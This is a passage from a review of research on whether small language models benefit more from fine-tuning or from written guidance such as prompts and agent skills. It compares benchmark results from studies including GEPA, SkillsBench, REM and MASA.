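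The researchers trained the 12B model on about 2,300 examples of outlining a workflow and 7,000 examples of filling in its steps. The prompted models instead got detailed written guidelines, in prompts that averaged about 6,000 tokens for an outline. All the models also received suggestions from a search of the customer's system. The researchers scored each workflow by how closely it matched a reference version.

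The fine-tuned model beat the best larger models by 7.2 points on 108 requests from expert users and by 12.4 points on 1,072 workflows from ten customers. A prompted model of the same size and design as the fine-tuned one did poorly. This is the study's closest comparison at equal size, but the prompted model was the instruction-tuned version, while the fine-tuned model started from the base version.

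Part of the advantage came from learning ServiceNow's conventions. For example, a request to "lookup incident tasks and close them" implies a loop. The people who labelled the training data had instructions for such cases. On requests with unstated steps, the fine-tuned model scored 65.1, compared with 58.5 for GPT-4o and 57.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scoring also uses only one reference workflow per request, so a model loses points for a valid workflow that differs from it.

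The fine-tuned model was weaker than Gemini on logic. It averaged 63.8 on workflows with loops, parallel branches or error handling, compared with Gemini's 70.0, and often left out steps that these structures depend on.

A company might reasonably care more about its own conventions than about which method is better in principle. But ServiceNow had thousands of labelled examples, wrote its prompts by hand and did not fine-tune the larger models. Its fine-tuned 12B model did better than those particular prompted models, and newer models have since overtaken all of them.

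### An optimised prompt against reinforcement learning

Prompts can also improve through trial and error. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a program that does this in a loop:

1. It runs the current prompt on three training examples and collects the outputs, the scores and written feedback on what went wrong.
2. A language model reads all of this and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same three examples, the program tests it on a larger validation set.
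4. The program then chooses another prompt to improve, from those that did best on at least one validation example. This stops it from spending all its time on one early success.

One task was to answer questions by searching Wikipedia more than once. The starting prompt for the second search contained only a request for a query. The final prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini was a long list of lessons about how to search, distilled from past runs. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the next search should be for the region.

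Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model attempts each question several times (12 in this case), and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The GRPO runs trained Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with LoRA, using 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100 attempts and did not change the model's weights. The table gives the scores in percent.

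| Task | Qwen3 8B | After GRPO | With GEPA's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench (maths) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
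| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

This is strong evidence that an 8B model can benefit from detailed written guidance, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models need training instead. Qwen3 8B also generated its own prompts.

However, GEPA had more information than GRPO. On the two tasks where it beat GRPO by the most, its feedback listed the documents the model still had to find, while GRPO received only a score. Being able to use such feedback is an advantage of working in text, but because of this difference, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing a prompt rather than weights.

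GRPO did better on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so a 6-point difference is about two problems. Agrawal and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning with GRPO on a simpler version of HoVer and found a similar gap, so LoRA probably did not cause the gap there. They did not compare GEPA with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, the method ServiceNow used.

The prompts written by and for Qwen3 8B also worked unchanged in GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts that GEPA had optimised for GPT-4.1 mini. A LoRA file trained for Qwen3 8B would be useless in a model with different weights.

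### Reading a policy or learning from labels

Content moderation involves the same choice. A website can give a model its written policy and ask whether each post breaks it, or train a classifier on posts people have labelled.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) introduced two models for the prompting approach, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained them to reason from whatever policy they receive, so fine-tuning also shaped them. The table shows F1 scores from *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*.

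| Model | OpenAI's moderation test | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| 20B, before policy training | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| 20B, after policy training | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| 120B, before policy training | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| 120B, after policy training | 82.9% | 79.3% |

The smaller model gained more and caught up with the larger one. This suggests that training a model to use written guidance can make up for a difference in size, though neither model is small in the sense used here.

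OpenAI has seen classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples outperform its policy-reading models, though the report gives no scores. Policy-reading models can also take a lot of time and computation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or when getting an explanation with each label matters more than speed.

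Applying several policies at once remains difficult. On OpenAI's internal test of this, the 120B model was 46.3% accurate and GPT-5 was 43.2% accurate, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

### Choosing a method

The shop that wants its assistant to check order dates has a one-sentence instruction and no labelled conversations, so it should start by putting the instruction in the prompt. Choosing between prompting and fine-tuning is harder when labelled conversations are available.

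The evidence is mixed when there are only a few examples. Lampinen and colleagues ran a small experiment on learning a procedure, which is closer to a behavioural rule than their tests on facts. Gemini 1.5 Flash had to transform formulas by invented rules, such as turning b^x into x^b and "sin" into "meep". Prompting generally did better with few examples, but more examples barely improved it, while they did improve fine-tuning. The researchers scored answers by their overlap with the correct text, so an incorrect formula could still score highly.

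Training becomes more attractive with thousands of examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest LoRA or prompt tuning for a few thousand examples, LoRA for somewhat larger datasets, and full fine-tuning for millions. The point at which one method began to outperform another varied so much between their tasks that they could not give a general figure.

How closely future cases will resemble the examples also matters. When Mosbach and colleagues used more training data, their smallest models improved on familiar questions but still did poorly on HANS, while larger models improved on both. A small model trained on many refund conversations might therefore handle refunds well but still go wrong when a customer wants an exchange.

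Fine-tuning can also weaken other abilities. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning usually made models worse at using worked examples in a prompt, and more training data often made the decline larger. LoRA and prompt tuning preserved most of that ability, which is a good reason to prefer LoRA if the shop plans to keep giving the trained model new instructions.

Fine-tuning makes most sense for a task that will stay the same. *SLM Finetuning for Natural Language to Domain Specific Code Generation in Production* (2026) describes a workflow tool, similar to ServiceNow's, that uses small models fine-tuned with LoRA. The reasons for fine-tuning are that the task has stable boundaries and that a fine-tuned model has less text to process before it answers.

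Model size affects the choice between prompting and fine-tuning mainly by changing how well a model can use its prompt. The GPT-2 models could hardly use examples, so training was the only method that worked. Qwen3 8B could use long instructions, and gained more from them on average than from reinforcement learning. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success partly to recent improvements in how well models follow instructions. If they are right, the results for OPT and GPT-2 underestimate what prompting can do for a small model today. Repeating Mosbach and colleagues' experiment with current instruction-tuned models could show by how much.

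## What small and large models gain from written guidance

Qwen3 8B's results with GEPA show that a small model can benefit from written guidance, but studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models benefit more. In one study, a cheap Google model gained very little from skills that greatly helped a larger one. In others, weaker models gained the most, and guidance made some of the strongest models worse. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the models, because a smaller model can gain more points from guidance than a larger one and still follow it less completely.

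### Skills on 87 professional tasks

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from professional work, such as analysing hedge fund filings or scheduling a factory's machines. Most would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task comes with one or more skills, which must apply to a whole class of problems and can't contain the answer.

The researchers tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, runs its commands and makes skills available. Each combination tried every task three times with the skills and three times without, and a program marked each attempt pass or fail.

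The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 points. Gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smallest in mathematics and operations research (9.7 points). In one task, agents had to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without the skill, they improvised their statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The skill provided the US Geological Survey's standard method and the function calls it needs, and the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

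Most users should expect less than the average gain, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter for quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They didn't test whether irrelevant text of the same length would have changed the scores.

### Larger and smaller tiers in the same harness

Two of Google's models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, ran in the same harness, OpenHands. Flash Lite's pass rate went from 16.0% to 20.1%, and Pro's went from 33.8% to 52.8%:

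Flash Lite: gain = 20.1 − 16.0 = 4.1 points; normalised gain = 4.1 ÷ (100 − 16.0) = 4.9%

Pro: gain = 52.8 − 33.8 = 19.0 points; normalised gain = 19.0 ÷ (100 − 33.8) = 28.7%

Flash Lite had more room to improve but improved much less. Its true gain may be zero, since each of its two scores has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

The table shows this pair and three others, all in OpenHands. Some gains differ by 0.1 from the rounded scores.

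| Model | Without skills | With skills | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
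| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 | 20.5% |

The larger tier gained more in three of the four pairs, by either measure. In the Claude pair, the smaller tier gained slightly more. The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because its models started with almost equal scores and the larger one gained 6 points more. The GPT models come from different generations, so the difference in their gains may not be due to size.

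None of these models is known to have 10 billion parameters or fewer. The results compare large models with cheaper ones and may not hold for models small enough to run on a phone.

A smaller model with skills can match a larger one without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with skills passed 47.2% of the time, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.7 and 45.7% for Opus 4.8 without skills. Flash Lite with skills, however, was still almost 14 points behind Pro without them. The larger model can usually use the skills too, and Opus 4.7 regained its lead over Sonnet when it had them. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), switching to a larger model raised the success rate more than rewriting the skill for the small one.

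### Larger gains for smaller models

Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*. They work at Tessl, which runs a registry of skills. They took about 500 public skills, had AI agents generate about 1,000 tasks from them, and tested 19 models with and without the skills.

Each attempt got two scores out of 100. Goal completion measures whether the result is correct, and instruction following measures whether the agent worked the way the skill prescribes. For example, one skill tells agents to use a website's new command, "hf", instead of an older one. Without the skill, the agent kept using the old command.

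The table shows some of the results. The normalised gains follow from the scores in the two columns before them.

| Model | Instruction following without skill | With skill | Normalised gain | Goal completion without skill | With skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 70% | 93.3 | 97.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 75.3 | 56% | 85.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 | 79.9 | 54% | 92.0 | 96.5 |
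| GPT-5.4 nano | 40.8 | 70.4 | 50% | 85.3 | 93.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.9 | 81.5 | 62% | 89.0 | 95.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.1 | 78.2 | 60% | 85.7 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 37.3 | 58.1 | 33% | 79.3 | 84.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 | 60.1 | 22% | 89.3 | 92.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 30.4 | 46.8 | 24% | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 18.6 | 25.2 | 8% | 45.7 | 50.0 |

Shaposhnikov and colleagues concluded that skills have a larger relative effect on smaller models. Instruction following improved more for the smaller model in each of these pairs: 31.7 points for Haiku and 28.2 for Opus, 29.6 for GPT-5.4 nano and 23.4 for GPT-5.4, and 32.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 29.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

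However, the larger model had the higher normalised gain in all three pairs and ended up following the skill more closely. Haiku learned more from the skill partly because it started further from what the skill prescribed.

In three other families, the smaller model gained less. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30 billion parameters, gained less than the 120-billion-parameter Super, Flash Lite gained less than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek V4 Flash gained slightly less than V4 Pro. Li and colleagues found the same for the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs. In both studies, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more points than Opus 4.7.

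Size does not explain every case of weak adherence. Kimi K2.6 completed its goals about as well as GPT-5.4 nano did but followed the skills much less. Shaposhnikov and colleagues suggest that Kimi's training may have lacked relevant data.

A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the scores. It was also one of the 19 models tested and had the largest overall gain, so independent judges would make the results more convincing.

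### How scoring can reverse the result

Li and colleagues gave no credit for a partly correct attempt, whereas Shaposhnikov and colleagues gave points for each requirement met. Suppose a skill has ten steps, and success on each is independent of the others. The table shows what could happen to two imaginary models.

| Model | Steps done correctly, without → with skill | Gain | All ten steps correct, without → with skill | Gain |
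|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 50% → 80% | 30 points | 0.1% → 10.7% | 11 points |
| Larger | 70% → 95% | 25 points | 2.8% → 59.9% | 57 points |

The smaller model gains more from written guidance when scoring gives partial credit for each step, but the larger model gains five times as much as the smaller one when only a perfect attempt counts. Partial credit is useful if a person will finish the work, while the pass rate is more relevant if the agent works alone.

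A high score without a skill also limits how much a model can gain from one. Opus 4.8 scored 93.3 for goal completion without a skill, so it could gain at most 6.7 points, while Haiku could gain up to 14.7. In the tests by Li and colleagues, even the best combination passed only about half the time without skills, so the strong models had plenty of room to improve.

The baselines also measure different things. A pass rate without skills measures whether a model can do the task, while an instruction-following score without the skill measures how often a model happens to follow instructions it has not seen. Larger models do this more often, perhaps because they know more of the usual conventions, so they have less to gain. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours the attempts with skills.

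*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) also provides some evidence from a model that is small by the definition used here. Researchers put the skill directly in the prompt and called the model once per task. On tasks from generative AI work, Google's Gemma 4 E4B gained 14.2 points and GPT-5.4 gained 3.1. Each figure is for whichever of two skills helped that model more, so both somewhat overstate the typical gain. They still show that a small model can benefit a lot from a skill when it doesn't have to find the skill or manage a long task.

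### When guidance makes strong models worse

*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) found signs, in agents that fix software bugs, that written guidance can make a strong model perform worse. A strong model may gain little because it already scores near the maximum, but that doesn't explain why it would get worse.

They started with records of 300 solved bugs, each tens of thousands of tokens long. A language model condensed each record into a document of about 270 tokens on how to locate the problem, understand it, fix it and check the fix. For each of 99 new bugs, a search picked the document that seemed most relevant, and the agent read it before starting. The table shows the percentage of bugs fixed. In the last column, the agent received a document made from the record that the benchmark labels as related, which ruled out search errors.

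| Agent's model | No document | Document found by search | Change (points) | Document from the labelled record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 24.2 | +4.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23.2 | 27.3 | +4.1 | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 32.3 | +1.0 | 32.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.5 | 39.4 | −8.1 | 42.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.5 | 50.5 | −2.0 | 50.5 |

The three weaker models improved and the two strongest got worse. The losses remained when the agents received the labelled document, so bad search results were not the main cause. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document helps an agent that doesn't know where to start, but distracts one that would have found the bug by itself.

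The comparison has only one run per model, and a point is about one bug. Without any document, Sonnet 4.5 fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs in three runs, so differences of one or two points mean little. Its gain from the document was 4.1 points in the single run but only 2.0 over all three. Only the drop for Opus 4.8 looks too large to be ordinary variation. That model did worse with every kind of memory the researchers tried, but they used the same single baseline run for every comparison, and that run may have been unusually good.

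The models also divide by ability rather than size. Opus 4.6 is in the weaker group and Sonnet 5 is in the stronger one, although Opus is Anthropic's larger tier.

Guidance can also help strong models. GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 points from skills in OpenHands. The effect may depend on the type of guidance. The flood skill supplied a method that the agents rarely found on their own, whereas a document about an old bug mostly suggests where to look. But even good skills can hurt performance. Li and colleagues found lower average pass rates with skills on 13 of their 87 tasks, in some cases because the skill replaced a better approach that the agent would have used.

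Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, offer a possible reason why weaker agents often gain more. They classified how agents use skills and found that 65.7% of cases involved steadying the agent's procedure, while only 4.5% involved supplying explicit knowledge. A strong agent may already work steadily enough to need less of this help.

### Lessons from a stronger model

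The guidance in these experiments came from several sources. People often want a strong model to write guidance for a weaker one, and two 2025 studies tested this setup more directly.

*Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) stored past runs with short scripts summarising them. For each new task, the agent received the memories from the most similar past tasks. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household jobs such as heating an egg, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 42.1% to 77.9% and Qwen2.5 72B's from 41.3% to 77.2%.

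Fang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o's memory to Qwen2.5 14B, which is slightly too large to count as small here. On TravelPlanner, a trip-planning test, the 14B model completed 5% more tasks and needed 1.6 fewer steps on average. This shows that a weaker model can use a stronger one's notes, but they did not report how well the 14B model does with its own notes.

The larger models' results on TravelPlanner were less consistent. Memory raised all three models' common-sense scores. On strict requirements, it raised Qwen2.5 72B's score from 7.3 to 14.2 but lowered GPT-4o's from 12.9 to 9.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 33.1 to 30.1. In the bug-fixing experiment, too, the weakest model improved and the stronger ones got worse.

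In *Inference-Time Distillation*, Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used demonstrations instead of summaries. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's actions and reasoning on a few hundred tasks. A cheaper student model then did new tasks, and before each step the system searched the recordings for similar moments and added them to the student's context. The second test, AppWorld, involves writing code to operate apps such as email and calendars.

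| Model | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with demonstrations | AppWorld, alone | AppWorld, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18% | 87% | 28% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 87% | 11% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (teacher) | 89% | – | 83% | – |

On ALFWorld, both students nearly matched their teacher. On AppWorld, GPT-4.1 mini with demonstrations did slightly better than the larger GPT-4.1 without them (51%), at about a quarter of the cost. Sarukkai and colleagues did not report results for GPT-4.1 with demonstrations, so we can't tell which model gains more from them.

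The student could also hand a step to the teacher when three of its own attempts disagreed. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores to 96% and 66%, but part of that improvement came from the steps the teacher did.

Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini scored 94% on ALFWorld, higher than with demonstrations alone. On AppWorld, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B completed no tasks, although its training loss had settled normally. This result doesn't rule out fine-tuning on AppWorld, but Sarukkai and colleagues took it as evidence that fine-tuning agents requires careful design and debugging.

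Models sometimes write poor guidance, even for themselves. Li and colleagues asked three strong models to write skills for a task without solving it, then gave the skills to a fresh copy of the same model. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Agents often never opened the skills, and some skills contained confident mistakes. Qwen3 8B did better with its own prompts in GEPA, which tested them before keeping them.

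### Loading, obeying and finishing

A low score with guidance can have several causes. If the shop turns its refund rule into a skill and the assistant still mishandles a refund, it may not have opened the skill, may have opened it but not followed it, or may have followed it but miscounted the days. The shop could make sure the assistant sees the rule by putting it directly in the prompt, but that would not fix the miscounting, which needs a more capable model or a tool that counts days.

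Many agents see only the name and a short description of each skill until they open it. In OpenHands, Flash Lite opened a task's skill in 46% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 54%. The harness has a large effect, since Pro opened skills in 90% of attempts in Google's Gemini CLI.

Flash Lite opened a skill in 46% of attempts and Pro in 54%, so failure to open skills explains little of the difference between their gains. If a skill has no effect until the agent opens it, dividing each model's gain by these shares gives the average gain on attempts where it opened one. That is about 9 points for Flash Lite (4.1 ÷ 0.46) and 35 for Pro (19.0 ÷ 0.54). These estimates are rough because the two models may have opened skills on different tasks.

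Larger models are not clearly better at choosing a skill from a long list. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o both chose the right skill more than 90% of the time from lists of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from a list of 200. Agents can also fail to load a skill they planned to use. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) describes a run in which GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise control task, loaded one, and failed.

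This problem seems to be shrinking. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), which tested newer models including Claude Haiku 5.5, agents read a skill in at least 93% of attempts. But in every setting on one benchmark, the agent failed a few tasks that it had passed without skills, even though it had read the skill for each of those tasks and the teacher had passed them.

An agent may open a skill but ignore it. *Skill Following* (2026) examined 85 cases in which an agent succeeded without skills but failed after retrieving one. Most often, the final answer showed no clear sign that the agent had used the skill's content. The extra text may have distracted the agent without guiding it.

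Other agents use the skill and still fail. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) classified failures caused by skills and attributed 68.8% to faults in how the agent carried out the task. Only 1.6% came from applying a skill to the wrong kind of task.

Of these studies, the tests by Shaposhnikov and colleagues best distinguish failure to follow instructions from inability to do the task, because they score instruction following and goal completion separately. Kimi K2.6 scored 92.0 for goal completion but only 60.1 for instruction following, so it could do the tasks but often did not do them as the skill prescribed. Nemotron 3 Super's instruction following rose by 16 points with skills, while its goal completion stayed at 66.0.

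The separation isn't perfect, because an agent may lose instruction-following points for trying the right command but getting it wrong. The researchers also told the agents that relevant skills were available, so the results are little evidence of whether an agent would have opened them unprompted. Li and colleagues recorded whether agents opened skills and whether they passed, but did not score instruction-following.

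Chen and colleagues made sure every agent read its document, then counted how many of the document's file and function names the agent later used. Sonnet 4.5 used 69% of them, compared with 3% when it received an unrelated summary. This shows that the agent took in the document, but an agent can mention a file without following the advice about it.

Guidance can also fail because it leaves out what the agent needs. Sarukkai and colleagues had a language model examine 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher completed but the student failed. It identified a cause for 48 of the failures. In 33 of these, the demonstrations did not show a behaviour the task required, while in only one the demonstrations showed the behaviour but the student did not apply it. If these diagnoses are right, this student would benefit more from better demonstrations than from following the existing ones more closely.

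No published result yet separates loading a skill, following it and finishing the task in the same set of runs. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that comes closer, but it has only four tasks so far and no results. Each model will work without skills, with skills that a person has picked for the task, and with a whole library to choose from. The difference between the last two conditions measures how much an agent loses by having to find the right skill. The test also records which skills the agent loaded and every action it took, so researchers could check whether it followed those skills.

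The shop could do a simple version of this with its own records. For each refund conversation, it would note whether the assistant opened the skill, whether it looked up the date before mentioning a refund, and whether it decided correctly. Comparing a small model with a large one on all three would show where the small one falls behind.

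## How much guidance to give, and in what form

If a small model doesn't follow parts of a long handbook, a shop could shorten the handbook, spell out every step, or let the model write its own notes. Researchers tested versions of all three approaches in 2026. In one experiment, very detailed instructions made small models perform worse, but there is little evidence that small models need fewer instructions.

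### Lessons from an agent's own work

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a system that IBM uses in its products to let agents learn from past runs. They tested it on AppWorld's simulated apps. The system has three steps:

1. In extraction, a language model reads the record of each practice task and writes one to three short lessons about what to do next time. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 records.
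2. In merging, the system groups similar lessons, and the model combines them only if following one amounts to following the other. Each resulting guideline keeps a count of the lessons behind it, called its support. DeepSeek ended up with 191 guidelines, of which 144 came from a single lesson.
3. In selection, the system gives the agent either all the guidelines or a subset. The subset contains those with a support of at least three, plus some from practice tasks similar to the current one.

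Each model wrote and merged its own lessons, without a stronger teacher. The table shows the percentage of the 168 test tasks that each model completed (164 tasks for Gemma).

| Model | No guidelines | All its guidelines | Number of guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 95.2 | 207 |
| GLM-5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 89.3 | 191 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 64.6 | 87 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9 | 51.2 | 199 |

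DeepSeek kept improving as it received more guidelines, scoring 82.7% with 12, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did best with a selection of about 29, scoring 55.4%.

Much of DeepSeek's gain came from lessons that had appeared only once. When the researchers first asked for a small set of highly relevant rules, they got 12 that read well but raised DeepSeek's score by only 2.9 points, compared with 9.5 for the full set. However, DeepSeek used 78% more tokens per task with the full set.

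### Do weaker models need less guidance?

Jayaram and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit from more guidelines, while a weak model gains more from a few selected ones, though the evidence about weak models is limited.

The difference between 29 and 199 guidelines was about seven tasks. Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than five tasks as noise, and they ran gpt-oss-120b only once with the full set. They also chose the best of its four configurations by their scores on the test tasks, which tends to inflate the best score. With a fixed set of 24 guidelines, the model scored 53.6%, too close to 51.2% to count as different.

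The full set also helped gpt-oss-120b, which gained 11.3 points. This was more than DeepSeek gained, although gpt-oss-120b's normalised gain was smaller (19% against 47%). gpt-oss-120b scored 54.8% with ACE, another memory system, which puts its entire playbook in the prompt. ACE's prompt differs in other ways too, but this result suggests that length alone doesn't overwhelm the model.

Alternatively, gpt-oss-120b may have written worse guidelines than DeepSeek, in which case selection would help by leaving out bad advice. Selection also favours guidelines relevant to the current task. Giving gpt-oss-120b DeepSeek's guidelines would help separate these explanations.

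"Weak" here means a low score without guidelines, and none of these models is small. gpt-oss-120b has almost four times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B, although it uses only some of them for each token. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that Gemma gained only 1.2 points because it was too weak to apply its guidelines. A low starting score can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma started 23.5 points above gpt-oss-120b.

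Tests with long lists of rules don't necessarily support giving models less guidance. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing an essay under 10 to 160 rules, and by 80 rules no model produced a fully compliant answer. But every rule applied to the essay at once, whereas an AppWorld agent with 191 guidelines can ignore most of them on any given task and mainly has to recognise which ones matter.

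### A wrong guideline, faithfully followed

An agent can also fail because it follows its guidance. Apps often return long lists one page at a time, and many of IBM's practice runs produced lessons about this. The guideline merged from these lessons was to keep requesting pages until one had fewer items than the page limit.

The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the app's default was 5. Because the first page had fewer than 20 items, the agent stopped and missed all the later pages. It failed a task that it had passed without guidelines.

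The rule works only if the agent knows the limit. Jayaram and colleagues rewrote the rule by hand to tell the agent to set a limit itself and continue until it gets an empty page. The agent then passed the task. Its score on the hardest tasks rose from 66.7% to 73.0%, a difference of only about four tasks.

The faulty guideline had high support, but support measures how often a lesson came up, not whether it is correct. A test of adherence would not have caught the problem either. Similarly, if a customer has placed two orders, the assistant can follow the shop's rule and still look up the date of the wrong order.

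### Whole tasks or parts of tasks

How much of a task a skill covers also matters. In *Break It Down, Pass It On*, Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026) had models write skills from whole tasks or from single subtasks, then retrieved five at a time for new tasks. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, written skills based on whole tasks lowered gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 27.3% to 17.0%. They lowered the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate by almost as many percentage points, from 68.1% to 58.0%.

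With subtask skills, gpt-oss-120b barely changed (26.4% to 25.2%) and Gemini improved from 68.3% to 72.4%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a skill summarising a whole task is too closely tied to that task and distracts the agent on others. Qwen3 235B was an exception, rising from 7.4% to 18.0% with whole-task skills. Qwen3 4B and 8B completed under 4% of the tasks in every condition, so their results are weak evidence about small models.

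### The same principles in more or less detail

In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested small models on ALFWorld's household tasks, which are easier. They wrote a concise and a detailed version of an existing set of skills, both based on the same principles. The concise skill for heating food is "Open microwave, put object in, heat it." The detailed one lists six commands in order and warns about two common mistakes. The table shows success rates in percent, with the original skills in the "Standard" column.

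| Model | No skills | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1 | 16.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 27.9 | 25.0 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.9 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.4 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.7 | 12.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.9 | 15.7 | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.4 | 36.4 | 35.0 | 44.3 |

All three small models did worst with the detailed skills, while Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B did best with them.

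The smaller differences in the table are unreliable, because each score comes from about 140 tasks. Qwen3 4B's improvement with the standard skills amounts to only four tasks. The Qwen3 percentages also imply that the concise and detailed versions were tested on a slightly different mix of tasks from the other two conditions. Adjusting for the mix changes the scores without skills by less than a point, so the difference in mix can't explain the large drops. The detailed skills are much longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether their length or their particular steps caused the harm.

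Qwen3 8B did best without skills. With the standard skills, its success rate on the simplest job, putting an object somewhere, fell from 54.3% to 17.1%, but its success rate on heating rose from 6.2% to 31.2%. Yu and colleagues found in the records that the model explored too much when it had skills, though it often took a short, direct route without them. The model was evidently responding to the guidance, which was a bad fit for a job it could already do.

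### Skills rewritten for each model

Yu and colleagues also built MASA, a system that adapts skills to a particular model. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads records of failed tasks and a description of the target model's strengths and weaknesses, then rewrites the skills. MASA tests the new versions on practice tasks and builds on those that score best. For comparison, DeepSeek also rewrote the skills once using only the description.

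| Model | No skills | Standard skills | Rewritten once | Rewritten by MASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |

The 8B model, which the standard skills had harmed, gained 25.8 points from MASA's and easily beat the 32B model with standard skills.

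Better wording explains only part of this improvement. For the three larger models, a single rewrite added only 2 to 4 points to the score with standard skills. Most of the improvement came from the repeated trials, which also show what works in the tasks. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, MASA even gave the models different policies. If the exact colour isn't available, the 4B model's skill is to leave the product, and the 8B model's is to buy the closest match for partial credit.

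With MASA, the 4B model scored 14.3 points higher than it did without skills, while the other models gained 25.8 to 29.3 points. Tailoring the skills therefore did not remove the disadvantage of being small. Testing the 4B model with the 8B model's skills would show how much the tailoring matters.

### Shorter skills for a smaller and a larger model

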